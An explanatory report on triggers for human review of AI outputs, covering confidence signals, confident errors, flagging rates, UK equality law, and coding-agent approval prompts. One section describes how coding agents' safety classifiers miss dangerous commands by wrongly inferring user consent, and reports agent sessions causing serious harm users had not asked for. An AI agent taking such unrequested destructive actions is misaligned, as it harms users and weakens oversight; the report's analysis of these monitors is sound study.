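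An early experiment had already shown the weakness of token probabilities. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers correct code written by OpenAI's Codex, a model from before ChatGPT. Some of the code had highlights on the tokens to which Codex had assigned the lowest probabilities, and some on the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. The edit highlights made programmers faster, but the probability highlights did no better than no highlights.

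A token can be improbable without being wrong. When a programmer names a function, many names would do, so each has a low probability. In one task, the probability highlights fell on the function's name, while the edit highlights fell on a "1" that should have been "−1". But the experiment gave the edit highlights an unusual advantage. Six other programmers had already corrected each piece of code, and the share of them who changed a token became its edit probability. This made the edit highlights close to an answer key, so the result doesn't show that software could place them as well on new code.

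Gros and Devanbu tested a version that has to work on unseen code. They ran GPT-4o on programming problems, had stronger models find the smallest fix for each failed program, and counted a line as wrong if the fix changed it. Across 1,368 problems, token probabilities separated right lines from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.61. Disagreement between repeated answers reached 0.72, stated confidence 0.75, and probes on separate small models 0.76 to 0.78. The probes' raw probabilities were also much better calibrated than the other signals'.

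The probes lost most of this advantage on unfamiliar work. When Gros and Devanbu trained them on some collections of problems and tested them on a different one, the AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.67. A probe therefore suits an office with thousands of past files of the same kind and reliable corrections to train on, but it is a poor choice for a general assistant.

In a broader comparison, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 signals on models from three families and also found that results depend on the task. Two measures of agreement between repeated answers did best overall. Yet on one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the better-known of these measures had an AUROC of about 0.70 on trivia, 0.55 on programming and 0.46 on school mathematics, where it was worse than chance. The model answered without writing out its reasoning and got nearly all the mathematics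 wrong, so a larger model would do better. Even so, an office can't assume that a signal will perform as well on grant files as it did in a published ranking.

### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong output that the system gives with high confidence. Repeated questioning is particularly bad at finding these errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time looks exactly like a model that is right. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated these cases by asking for 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. They measured how well each signal separated right answers from each kind of error, using four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of science and trivia questions.

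| Signal | AUROC on errors that varied | AUROC on errors that repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same probe plus a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Among the signals that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied and the worst at detecting errors that repeated. A repeated error has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, while some right answers vary a little and get a higher value. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. As models improve, confidence triggers may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

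How many errors a confidence trigger catches can depend heavily on the model. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) put about 6,100 questions about company filings to each of three open models and called an answer confident if eight further attempts all agreed with it. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate, with 70 percent of its answers right. Another 19 percent were confident errors, and only 11 percent were errors with some disagreement, so a trigger that flagged every answer without full agreement would have caught little more than a third of its mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B was right only 60 percent of the time, but the same trigger would have caught nearly nine in ten of its mistakes while flagging about two-thirds of its answers. An office that chooses a model for accuracy alone could end up with fewer errors overall but a larger share of them unflagged.

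Current commercial models have the same problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence from 0 to 100. It typically reported about 98 but was right about 82 percent of the time. When the evidence was buried, it gave 118 answers with a confidence of 90 or more, and about 22 of those were wrong. Only five answers fell below 90, and four of them were wrong. Flagging only the answers below 90 for review would therefore have missed about five out of six errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

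Some confident errors may come from the training data. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares classifiers that detect hate speech on TikTok. Classifiers trained on labels from language models were more confident in their errors than those trained on human labels, and they made 11 to 39 percent of their errors with more than 90 percent confidence. Most of their errors fell below that level, so confidence still had some use as a trigger for review.

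One remedy is to add a second model. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same mistake on a question, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made that mistake too only 9.6 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore added a probe of a second model, which improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test. Another remedy is calibration training, which teaches a model to state its confidence more accurately. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), this training turned most of a model's errors into low-confidence ones without making its reasoning less accurate. Buyers of a finished model depend on the developer for such training, but they can add a second model themselves.

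### How many errors a flag catches

Trigger sensitivity is the share of all wrong outputs that the trigger flags. It means little without the share of outputs flagged, since a trigger that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100 percent. With random flags, the two shares are equal on average. Gulati and Wunder prove a simple identity that links them to the errors left over:

error rate among unflagged outputs = overall error rate × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − share flagged)

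The grant office's trigger flags 10 percent of the drafts and finds 60 percent of the errors, so the error rate among unflagged drafts is 0.05 × 0.4/0.9, or 2.2 percent. This matches the earlier count of 20 errors in 900 drafts.

Triggers that researchers have tested do worse than this invented one. Wang compared several ways to choose 20 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers for review. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) estimated how many major errors a risk ranking would find in translations from Pali. A panel of language models, not human experts, decided what counted as an error. *EviSearch* (2026) used two AI agents to fill in tables of clinical trial results and sent cells to a reviewer when the agents disagreed.

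| Task and trigger | Share of outputs flagged | Share of errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings, random choice | 20% | 20% |
| Company filings, P(True) | 20% | 37% |
| Company filings, probe | 20% | 45% |
| Pali translation, risk ranking | 20% | 40% of major errors |
| Pali translation, risk ranking | 40% | 63% of major errors |
| Clinical trial tables, disagreement between agents | 15.6% | 40% |

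When they flagged a fifth of the outputs or fewer, these triggers caught errors at about two to two and a half times the rate of a random choice. The translation ranking caught them at only about 1.6 times that rate at the larger review budget, while the invented office trigger caught them at six times. If the office's 156 flagged drafts contained 40 percent of its 50 errors, as with the clinical tables, each flagged draft would have a 12.8 percent chance of being wrong, just above the break-even point of 12.7 percent for a review. With a fifth of the drafts flagged, at the rates for the translation ranking or the company-filings probe, that chance would be 10 or 11 percent, and reviewing all the flagged drafts would lose more than it gained.

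This comparison is rough because the underlying error rates differ. About 30 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong, so even a perfect trigger that flagged 20 percent of all answers could have found only two-thirds of the errors. Still, the comparison gives an office with rare errors a reason to flag fewer drafts and look for ways to make reviews better or cheaper. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the drafts most likely to be wrong aren't always the ones most worth reviewing, because errors differ in their impact and in whether a reviewer can act on them.

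Researchers usually report AUROC, which can hide the share of errors an office would catch at its own review budget. Gulati and Wunder show that, at a given error rate, AUROC depends only on the share of errors caught, averaged over every possible review budget, so performance at a budget of 80 percent counts as much as performance at 5 percent. They compared a probe with the probability a model assigned to its answer being correct, using mathematics problems and models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. When reviewers could see only 5 percent of answers, the probe found between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors across six tests. In one of these tests, the AUROC comparison hadn't established any difference, yet the probe found 9.3 points more of the errors at the 5 percent budget.

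Flagging cases by confidence also saves less work when an organization has a fixed quality target. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) covers the task of assigning a patient's drugs to successive courses of treatment. To bring the remaining error down to 5 percent, clinicians had to review 81.9 percent of patients when they went in random order and 62.2 percent when they went in order of the language model's confidence. With the paper's own selection method, they still had to review 44.6 percent.

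Even when a trigger works as designed, most of the answers it flags can be right. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and agreed with the model on 35 of them. They also agreed with it on all 24 items drawn at random from the rest. With five errors in 40, they had little reason to doubt any one flagged item. The random sample was too small to show that the unflagged items were more accurate, since even with an error rate of 10 percent, a sample that size would contain no errors about one time in twelve.

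### Whose cases get flagged

The same threshold can flag some groups of people much more often than others. Sargeant and colleagues examine this in two hypothetical settings, a lender deciding on loans and a judge passing sentence using a prediction of reoffending. Past discrimination in lending has left some groups with thin or noisy credit records. These records give the model less useful information, so its predictions have higher entropy and more of these groups' applications get a yellow flag. Women and people from racialized communities may be similarly under-represented in the data used to predict reoffending.

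Some of the extra uncertainty is real, and some comes from poor calibration within the group, which good overall calibration can hide. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with 80 percent confidence and 800 are right. If 800 of the predictions are about a majority group and 84 percent of those are right, only 64 percent of the other 200 are right. The 0.8-bit threshold flags none of the predictions, although each one about the smaller group has a 36 percent chance of being wrong. If the model were instead underconfident about the smaller group, its members would get flags they didn't need.

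A flag's effect depends on the prediction it accompanies and on what the decision-maker then does. Sargeant and colleagues go through four combinations.

| Uncertain prediction | Decision-maker | Result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Agrees | Loan denied, or strict sentence | Accepting a biased prediction despite the flag |
| Low risk | Overrides | Loan denied, or strict sentence | Prejudice, or dislike of uncertain predictions |
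| Low risk | Agrees | Loan granted, or light sentence | Uncritical acceptance, and harm later if the borrower defaults |
| High risk | Overrides | Loan granted, or light sentence | Few such overrides may correct a real bias |

They worry most about the lender overriding a favorable prediction. Without the flag, the lender might have followed the model and granted the loan, but a flagged applicant may be rejected because the lender has useful knowledge that the model lacks, is prejudiced, or feels unsafe relying on an uncertain prediction. If the flags fall mainly on a disadvantaged group, the friction harms the people it was supposed to protect.

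Overriding an unfavorable prediction could help the same group, since a human may know that a thin record isn't necessarily a bad one. Sargeant and colleagues don't expect this to happen often. They cite a working paper by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023), which they summarize as finding that most overrides of an algorithm were no better than random or favored groups that were already advantaged. A small subset of decision-makers were more accurate and fairer than the model, but nobody can identify them beforehand. Sargeant and colleagues apply this result to both lenders and judges, although evidence about one kind of decision-maker is only a rough guide to another.

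In both settings the model predicts an event that hasn't happened yet, so the decision-maker has nothing to check the prediction against. A judge can't look up whether someone will reoffend the way a clerk can check a draft against a payslip. The flag shows the judge how unsure the model is, but not how to improve on its prediction.

American courts have used a similar warning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending, as long as the score wasn't the only basis for a sentence. It required five written warnings with every report, including one that some studies had questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges more skeptical, because judges have limited means to evaluate the tool and the score anchors their judgment. Since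 the warnings go with every report, they are blanket friction and don't help a judge identify which scores deserve more doubt.

### Friction and abstention under the Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010, which bans discrimination in services and public functions in Great Britain, covers both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and the law allows almost no justification for it. Indirect discrimination arises when a rule that applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. An organization can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

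Sargeant and colleagues think an entropy threshold is unlikely to be direct discrimination. Courts have generally looked for a very close link between a criterion and a protected characteristic, like the link between pregnancy and sex. Entropy also depends on data quality, conflicting information and how well the model fits, so its link to any one characteristic is looser. Indirect discrimination is the greater legal risk, and selective abstention differs from selective friction on this point.

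Under abstention, the lender withholds uncertain predictions from its staff. The applicants affected wait longer, and their result depends more on which loan officer they get. If one ethnic group has more uncertain predictions, that group bears more of this disadvantage. The lender could argue that abstention serves the legitimate aim of preventing wrongful refusals, but it would have to show that unaided staff make fewer mistakes on these cases and that no less burdensome alternative would work. That last point would be hard to show, because the lender might instead recalibrate the model, set different thresholds for different groups, or show the prediction with a flag.

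Under friction, everyone goes through the same process, but some cases come with extra information. Applicants are disadvantaged only if staff misread the flags, for instance by treating a warning as proof that an applicant is unreliable. Whether staff do this depends on the workplace. Friction also keeps the prediction available, which makes it easier to defend as proportionate. Sargeant and colleagues therefore consider it legally preferable, though not always lawful. If a lender's records showed that flags led to biased refusals, the lender would have to consider other measures, such as explaining the uncertainty in context, training staff, or making them write down their reasons for an override.

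Recalibrating the model within each group is the most direct remedy when a modeling mistake causes the extra flags. Recalibration can't remove flags that reflect a real lack of information, and small groups may have too few past cases to recalibrate on. Group-specific thresholds could even out the number of flags, but two people with equally uncertain predictions might then be treated differently because of their group. A rule that explicitly uses race or sex would need a separate legal check, since it could raise a direct discrimination question that a neutral threshold avoids.

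Public bodies must also consider equality in advance. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not require proof that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues infer that a public body would probably also breach the duty if it bought a prediction tool without asking the supplier about calibration within groups.

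Data protection law gives organizations an incentive to use token human review, which could weaken friction in practice. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, people have certain safeguards, including a right to human intervention, when a decision involves no meaningful human involvement. Adding a flag and a human reviewer may be enough to avoid these safeguards, even if the reviewer approves everything. To make token review harder, Sargeant and colleagues recommend that organizations log the entropy of each prediction, whether a flag appeared, and whether and why the reviewer agreed.

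Their legal argument doesn't depend on friction improving decisions, and they say it is still an open question whether it does. They call for studies of whether uncertainty flags lead to different override rates for different groups, and whether calibration within groups reduces the unequal burden.

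## Flagging cases by stakes, unusualness or the user

A trigger that relies on the AI's confidence will miss confident errors wherever the office sets the threshold. The office can instead choose cases by how serious a mistake would be, how much the file differs from those the system learned from, or how skilled the reviewing clerk is and how much they trust the AI.

### What a mistake would cost

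A stakes trigger flags cases where an error would do a lot of harm, however unlikely the error is. The grant office could flag every refusal and every grant above £20,000. It doesn't need a calibrated model for this, since the decision and the amount are in the draft.

Whether the office can undo a mistake matters as much as the size of the mistake. If the office pays a £12,000 grant in twelve monthly installments and discovers an error after two payments, it has lost £2,000. If it paid a lump sum, it may have lost all £12,000. Reversible actions need less checking beforehand because a later check can still limit the loss.

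A stakes flag doesn't indicate whether the draft is wrong. If refusals are wrong as often as other drafts, nineteen of every twenty flagged refusals are correct, and the clerk has little more reason to read them than before. The cost-benefit rule takes into account both the loss and the chance of an error. Its thresholds are 2.7 percent for refusals and 36 percent for grants, so a refusal with a 3 percent risk of error gets a review and a grant with a 10 percent risk doesn't, although a confidence trigger would flag the grant first.

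### Approval prompts in coding agents

AI coding agents show what happens when a stakes trigger is too broad. These agents write software by running commands on a programmer's computer, and some commands can delete data or publish confidential files. Until August 2026, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asked most users for approval before it ran commands or modified files. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. Its default mode requires the user's approval for anything outside that area, including many routine network requests (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

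Few of these actions are dangerous. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Requesting review only for those would interrupt the user about once every 125 actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97 percent. A careful user would also approve nearly every command if nearly all were harmless, so these figures don't prove carelessness.

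An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action, blocked the same commands 89 percent of the time.

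The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so combining their judgment with the classifier's would have raised the share caught from 89 to 89.6 percent. But this is a company's own study in support of a product change, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. According to the cost-benefit account, people check less when they have less to lose, so programmers working on their own projects may catch more.

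Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as the prompts piled up, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. If the damage from a dangerous command takes 40 hours to repair and a prompt takes five seconds to read, then asking at a 17 percent catch rate saves time when more than about one command in 4,900 is dangerous. At 5 percent, it saves time only when more than one in 1,440 is. Tiredness may explain part of the drop, but if the prompts themselves caused it, each unnecessary prompt takes five seconds and also makes the next useful one less effective. The office's rule leaves out the second effect because it treats every review as independent of the others.

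*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites studies in which Android users often didn't understand the permissions that apps requested. It points out that when a coding agent asks for permission, the developer has to judge both what the command would do and whether it fits the task they delegated.

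Many users turn approval prompts off. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 48 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules allowing any shell command or something practically equivalent, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found similar behavior at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python". They argue that frequent approval requests can make people less safe, because frustrated users remove the protection altogether.

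Users who turn off approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over the same range, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted rose from about 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent), so the figures don't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions.

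People seem to pay attention to plans. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual commands. They may reject a plan simply because they wanted something else, but *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern by observing four software engineers at a company in the Philippines. The engineers used the agent Cline to write a script that copies data between Excel files, and they put most of their effort into the plan. While Cline wrote and ran the code, two of them looked away from the screen, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, none of them could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could reliably summarize the first one.

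Four people working on one short task can't show how common this is. Still, both sources suggest that a designer who wants a programmer's attention should ask about a risky step while the programmer is reading the plan, before any commands run.

### Asking only about risky actions

In 2026 both companies introduced modes that ask the user far less often. Claude Code's version, auto mode, sorts actions into three tiers, as Anthropic describes:

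1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead, along with any that the user has approved in advance through a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the programmer can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites, goes to the classifier.

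The classifier's first stage is a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking. In the second stage, a slower model reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
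|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all false alarms but misses a larger share of dangerous actions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history. A stakes trigger for agents therefore has to estimate both the harm an action could do and what the user has authorized.

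In auto mode the software makes most of the decisions that the user used to make. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. The system asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's similar version with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed a decision. Under the old default, the user would have had to answer a prompt for each of the 720. Instead, a second model approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way in four of the seven cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three.

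These modes save a great deal of time. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The evidence on safety is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety system had already flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

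Whether the new modes improve safety also depends on how carefully users reviewed actions before. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backward for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The companies' figures count interruptions and blocked actions, so they don't show whether users read the few remaining requests more carefully than before.

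### Files unlike the training data

Some files need review because the system was not trained on any like them. Suppose the grant system was trained on households with incomes between £10,000 and £40,000. It calculates a score, s = (25 − income in thousands of pounds)/5, and converts it into a probability that the household qualifies, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An income of £20,000 gives a score of 1 and a probability of 73 percent. An income of £35,000 gives a score of −2 and a probability of 12 percent.

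A self-employed applicant then reports a loss of £60,000 for the year. The score is 17, and the system drafts "grant" with confidence that rounds to 100 percent. The entropy is almost zero, so no yellow flag appears. But the training data contained no business losses, and someone with a loss on paper can have large savings. The formula extends the pattern from ordinary incomes, so its confidence grows as the file gets further from the training data.

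A novelty trigger measures how far the file is from the training files, regardless of the answer. The software represents each file as a list of numbers, which can be the entries themselves for a form or a language model's internal activations for free text. It then calculates a distance, such as that to the most similar training file, and flags the case if the distance exceeds a threshold. The office might set the threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary files.

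Another common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account how the numbers usually vary together. For two quantities it is

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²)

where a and b are the number of standard deviations each quantity is from its average, and r is the correlation between them. Suppose income and rent have a correlation of 0.8. A household 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a d² of 2.5. A household 1.5 below average on income and 1.5 above on rent has a d² of 22.5. If both quantities follow a bell curve, only 1 percent of ordinary files have a d² above 9.2, so the trigger flags the second household, although neither its income nor its rent is strange alone. The household may be in real hardship, or the applicant may have left out someone's earnings. A clerk can find out by asking.

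This trigger can also catch typing errors, such as a monthly income entered in the box for annual income, and gradual changes in who applies. If the number of flagged files rises from ten a month to sixty, the office has reason to retest the whole system. Novelty also affects confidence triggers, because confidence signals can fail on unfamiliar material, as Gros and Devanbu's probes did.

A novelty trigger misses errors on ordinary files, which may include many of the mistakes a model repeats every time. It also can't detect a change in the rules. If the government raises the income limit for grants, the files look the same as before, so the trigger flags no more of them and the system goes on refusing households that now qualify.

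An unusual file isn't necessarily difficult, and the office can't use distance as the chance of error in its cost-benefit rule. To estimate that chance, it could review every flagged file for three months and count the mistakes. If 6 of 30 files were wrong, its best estimate would be 20 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 37 percent, so it could still be below the 12.7 percent threshold. A novelty trigger may also flag members of small or poorly documented groups more often, with the same risk of unequal treatment that Sargeant and colleagues describe for entropy. However, a clerk who has dealt with business losses for years may find the self-employed applicant's file easy, so reviewers can catch a high share of the system's mistakes on the files where it is weakest.

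### What the user knows

The same draft may need friction for one clerk but not another. Collins and colleagues tested selective friction with a trigger that depended on the user's expertise. In their trial, 100 people in the United States each answered 60 multiple-choice questions on American foreign policy, elementary mathematics, high school computer science and high school biology. The first 20, five per topic, were a quiz without AI help. For the other 40, participants could click a button to see an older OpenAI language model's answer, and after each question they learned whether they had answered correctly.

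The researchers randomly assigned 47 people to this plain version and 53 to the version with friction. In the friction version, anyone who had beaten the model's average on a topic in the quiz had to click a second button to see the model's answers on that topic. The button came with a question about whether they really wanted to see the prediction, and showed how many questions out of ten the model and the user were each expected to get right. The paper's formula reverses the condition for adding friction, but its description and its counts of who met friction follow the rule given here.

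| Topic | Model's accuracy | People who met friction (of 53) | Final accuracy, plain version | Final accuracy, friction version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | 30% | 42 | 40% | 46% |
| Mathematics | about 30% | 49 | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | about 90% | 0 | 67% | 67% |

The researchers had lowered the model's accuracy on foreign policy and computer science so that friction would appear in many of the cases. People in the friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often on all four topics, and none of the differences in accuracy was significant.

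People also clicked less in biology, where there was no friction. Collins and colleagues suggest that people may have generalized from the reminders that the model was weak on other topics, or that the reminders may have made them more confident in themselves. In a final questionnaire, the friction group estimated the model's accuracy in biology at 55 percent and their own at 48 percent, while the plain group estimated 60 and 40 percent. These differences are about the size of the statistical error in the estimates. The model was right about 90 percent of the time in biology, so people had good reason to consult it more.

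The trial can't show whether the extra click or the message caused the change. When the researchers asked why participants hadn't clicked, some mentioned being told that the AI would mostly be wrong. A message about accuracy might have worked without a second button. The trial also doesn't show that overreliance in the usual sense fell, because the researchers recorded only final answers and couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds after seeing the model's answers.

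A five-question quiz is also a rough measure of expertise. In mathematics, two right answers were enough to beat the model's 30 percent. Someone as good as the model would get at least two right 47 percent of the time, and someone guessing among four options would 37 percent of the time, so many of the 49 people who met friction in mathematics may have been no better than the model. The grant office could measure expertise more reliably, because it has years of each clerk's decisions. It would then slow down an experienced clerk who wants to see the draft on a kind of file they decide better alone. Collins and colleagues warn that if expertise differs between social groups, such a trigger will make some groups work harder than others for the same help.

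### How much the user trusts the AI

A clerk's trust in the system can change from one file to the next. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used trust as a trigger in experiments with laypeople and doctors. The laypeople answered science questions with two options, and the doctors diagnosed patients from short descriptions with four options. Each person made 30 decisions with a simulated AI. They decided alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

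Trust predicted what people did on the next case. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise. These errors remained even though everyone had to decide alone before seeing the AI's answer, a forcing function applied to every case.

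The researchers then tried interventions that applied only when a participant's last rating was 9 or 10. In one, the AI gave its answer with what the paper calls a counter-explanation, one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. Among high-trust decisions where the person had first disagreed with the AI, this reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 percent and improved final accuracy by 8 to 20 percent across three settings: the doctors, the laypeople with a well-calibrated AI, and the laypeople with an overconfident one. Another intervention made participants wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before deciding. It also reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, but was tested only on laypeople with the well-calibrated AI.

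Slowing people down with a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" had little effect on those who had low trust in the AI (rated 4 or below). Giving them reasons in favor of the AI's answer cut the share of correct answers they rejected by 13 to 31 percent.

For both kinds of explanation, the researchers included a group that saw the explanation on every case. Constant counter-explanations helped less than targeted ones, and with the overconfident AI, people who always saw them did worse when their trust was high than people who never saw them. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. These results favor targeting, but the statistical tests compared it with no intervention, not with constant explanations. No group got the forced pause on every case, so the experiment doesn't show whether targeting improved it.

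The results also come from few people. The researchers pooled decisions from all participants, so someone who often reported high trust counted more heavily. The trends were similar when they calculated results separately for each person with at least three relevant decisions, but most conditions had fewer than ten people for measuring overreliance or underreliance at extreme trust. In a last experiment, the researchers replaced the simulated AI with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and adjusted its explanations to each person's trust. Overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4 to 42.4 percent, again with 30 people per group.

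The trigger worked only because participants reported their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to estimate trust from behavior and results alone, including the AI's accuracy over the last five cases and a regression model trained on 45 other sessions. They judged each method by its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged moments that were really high-trust with the share of high-trust moments that the method found. No method scored above 0.5 out of 1 for high trust or for low trust.

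The grant office would therefore have to keep asking its clerks how much they trust the system. In a separate check, Srinivasan and Thomason found that asking didn't noticeably change people's decisions. But clerks who learned that a rating of 9 brought a delay could start answering 8. The participants also learned the right answer after every case, while a clerk may not learn of a mistake until an appeal months later, so the clerk's trust may have little to do with how often the system is right. Srinivasan and Thomason also note that high trust may do little harm when the AI is much more accurate than the person. In that case, a pause would mostly delay correct decisions.

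## What a flag asks of the user, and whether judgment improves

After the trigger flags a file, the office must choose what to require of the clerk, from noticing a colored mark to deciding the case without a draft. Each requirement is based on the assumption that a clerk who thinks harder about a wrong draft will correct it.

### Six demands and how to get around them

The table lists the demands from least to most effort, assuming the clerk does what the designer hoped.

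| Demand | Thought it should prompt | How a clerk can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| See a warning or highlight | Notice the doubt and look at that part of the file | Ignore it |
| Wait before approving | Read the file instead of approving by habit | Look at a phone until the button works |
| Give a reason for the decision | Find the evidence that supports it | Type "meets criteria", or copy the draft's own reasons |
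| Read a counter-argument | Imagine that the draft is wrong and test the idea | Scroll past it |
| Decide before seeing the draft | Form a view to compare with the draft | Guess, then switch to the draft |
| Decide with no draft | Assess the whole file | Guess, or treat the missing draft as a hint |

The counter-argument resembles one of the early forcing functions listed in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. For lighter friction, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests an extra click or a disclaimer at critical decision points.

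The order changes if the office ranks the demands by the least effort a clerk can get away with. A 30-second wait takes 30 seconds however little the clerk thinks. Recording a decision first takes only a moment if the clerk always types "grant". A heavy demand that the clerk can meet with a token response may therefore have less effect than a light one that the clerk can't avoid.

An office that asks for written reasons must also decide when to ask. Asking only when the clerk overrules a draft makes agreeing the easier choice on the files where the office wanted the clerk to question the draft. Asking only when the clerk agrees encourages needless corrections. Asking in both cases avoids the bias but adds routine typing. In the chatbot experiment described earlier, people who had to write a reply to a warning resisted bad recommendations no better than people who only saw the warning.

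Some direct evidence supports counter-arguments, which reduced overreliance among people who trusted the AI highly. Their phrasing may matter too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged claims better when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained its reasoning or gave no feedback. A question such as "Does this payslip cover the whole year?" gives the clerk something to check.

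### Highlights that replace checking

A highlight is supposed to send the reader to the doubtful part of an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people in the United States with at least an undergraduate degree and no medical job. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions, reading a response from GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, before answering each one. Four of the eight responses were wrong. Participants could follow the links in the response or search the web in a panel on the same screen.

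Four groups of 48 saw different amounts of information about the model's uncertainty. One group saw none, one saw a single percentage for the whole response, and one saw red shading on the uncertain words. The last group saw a diagram of the reasoning that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each.

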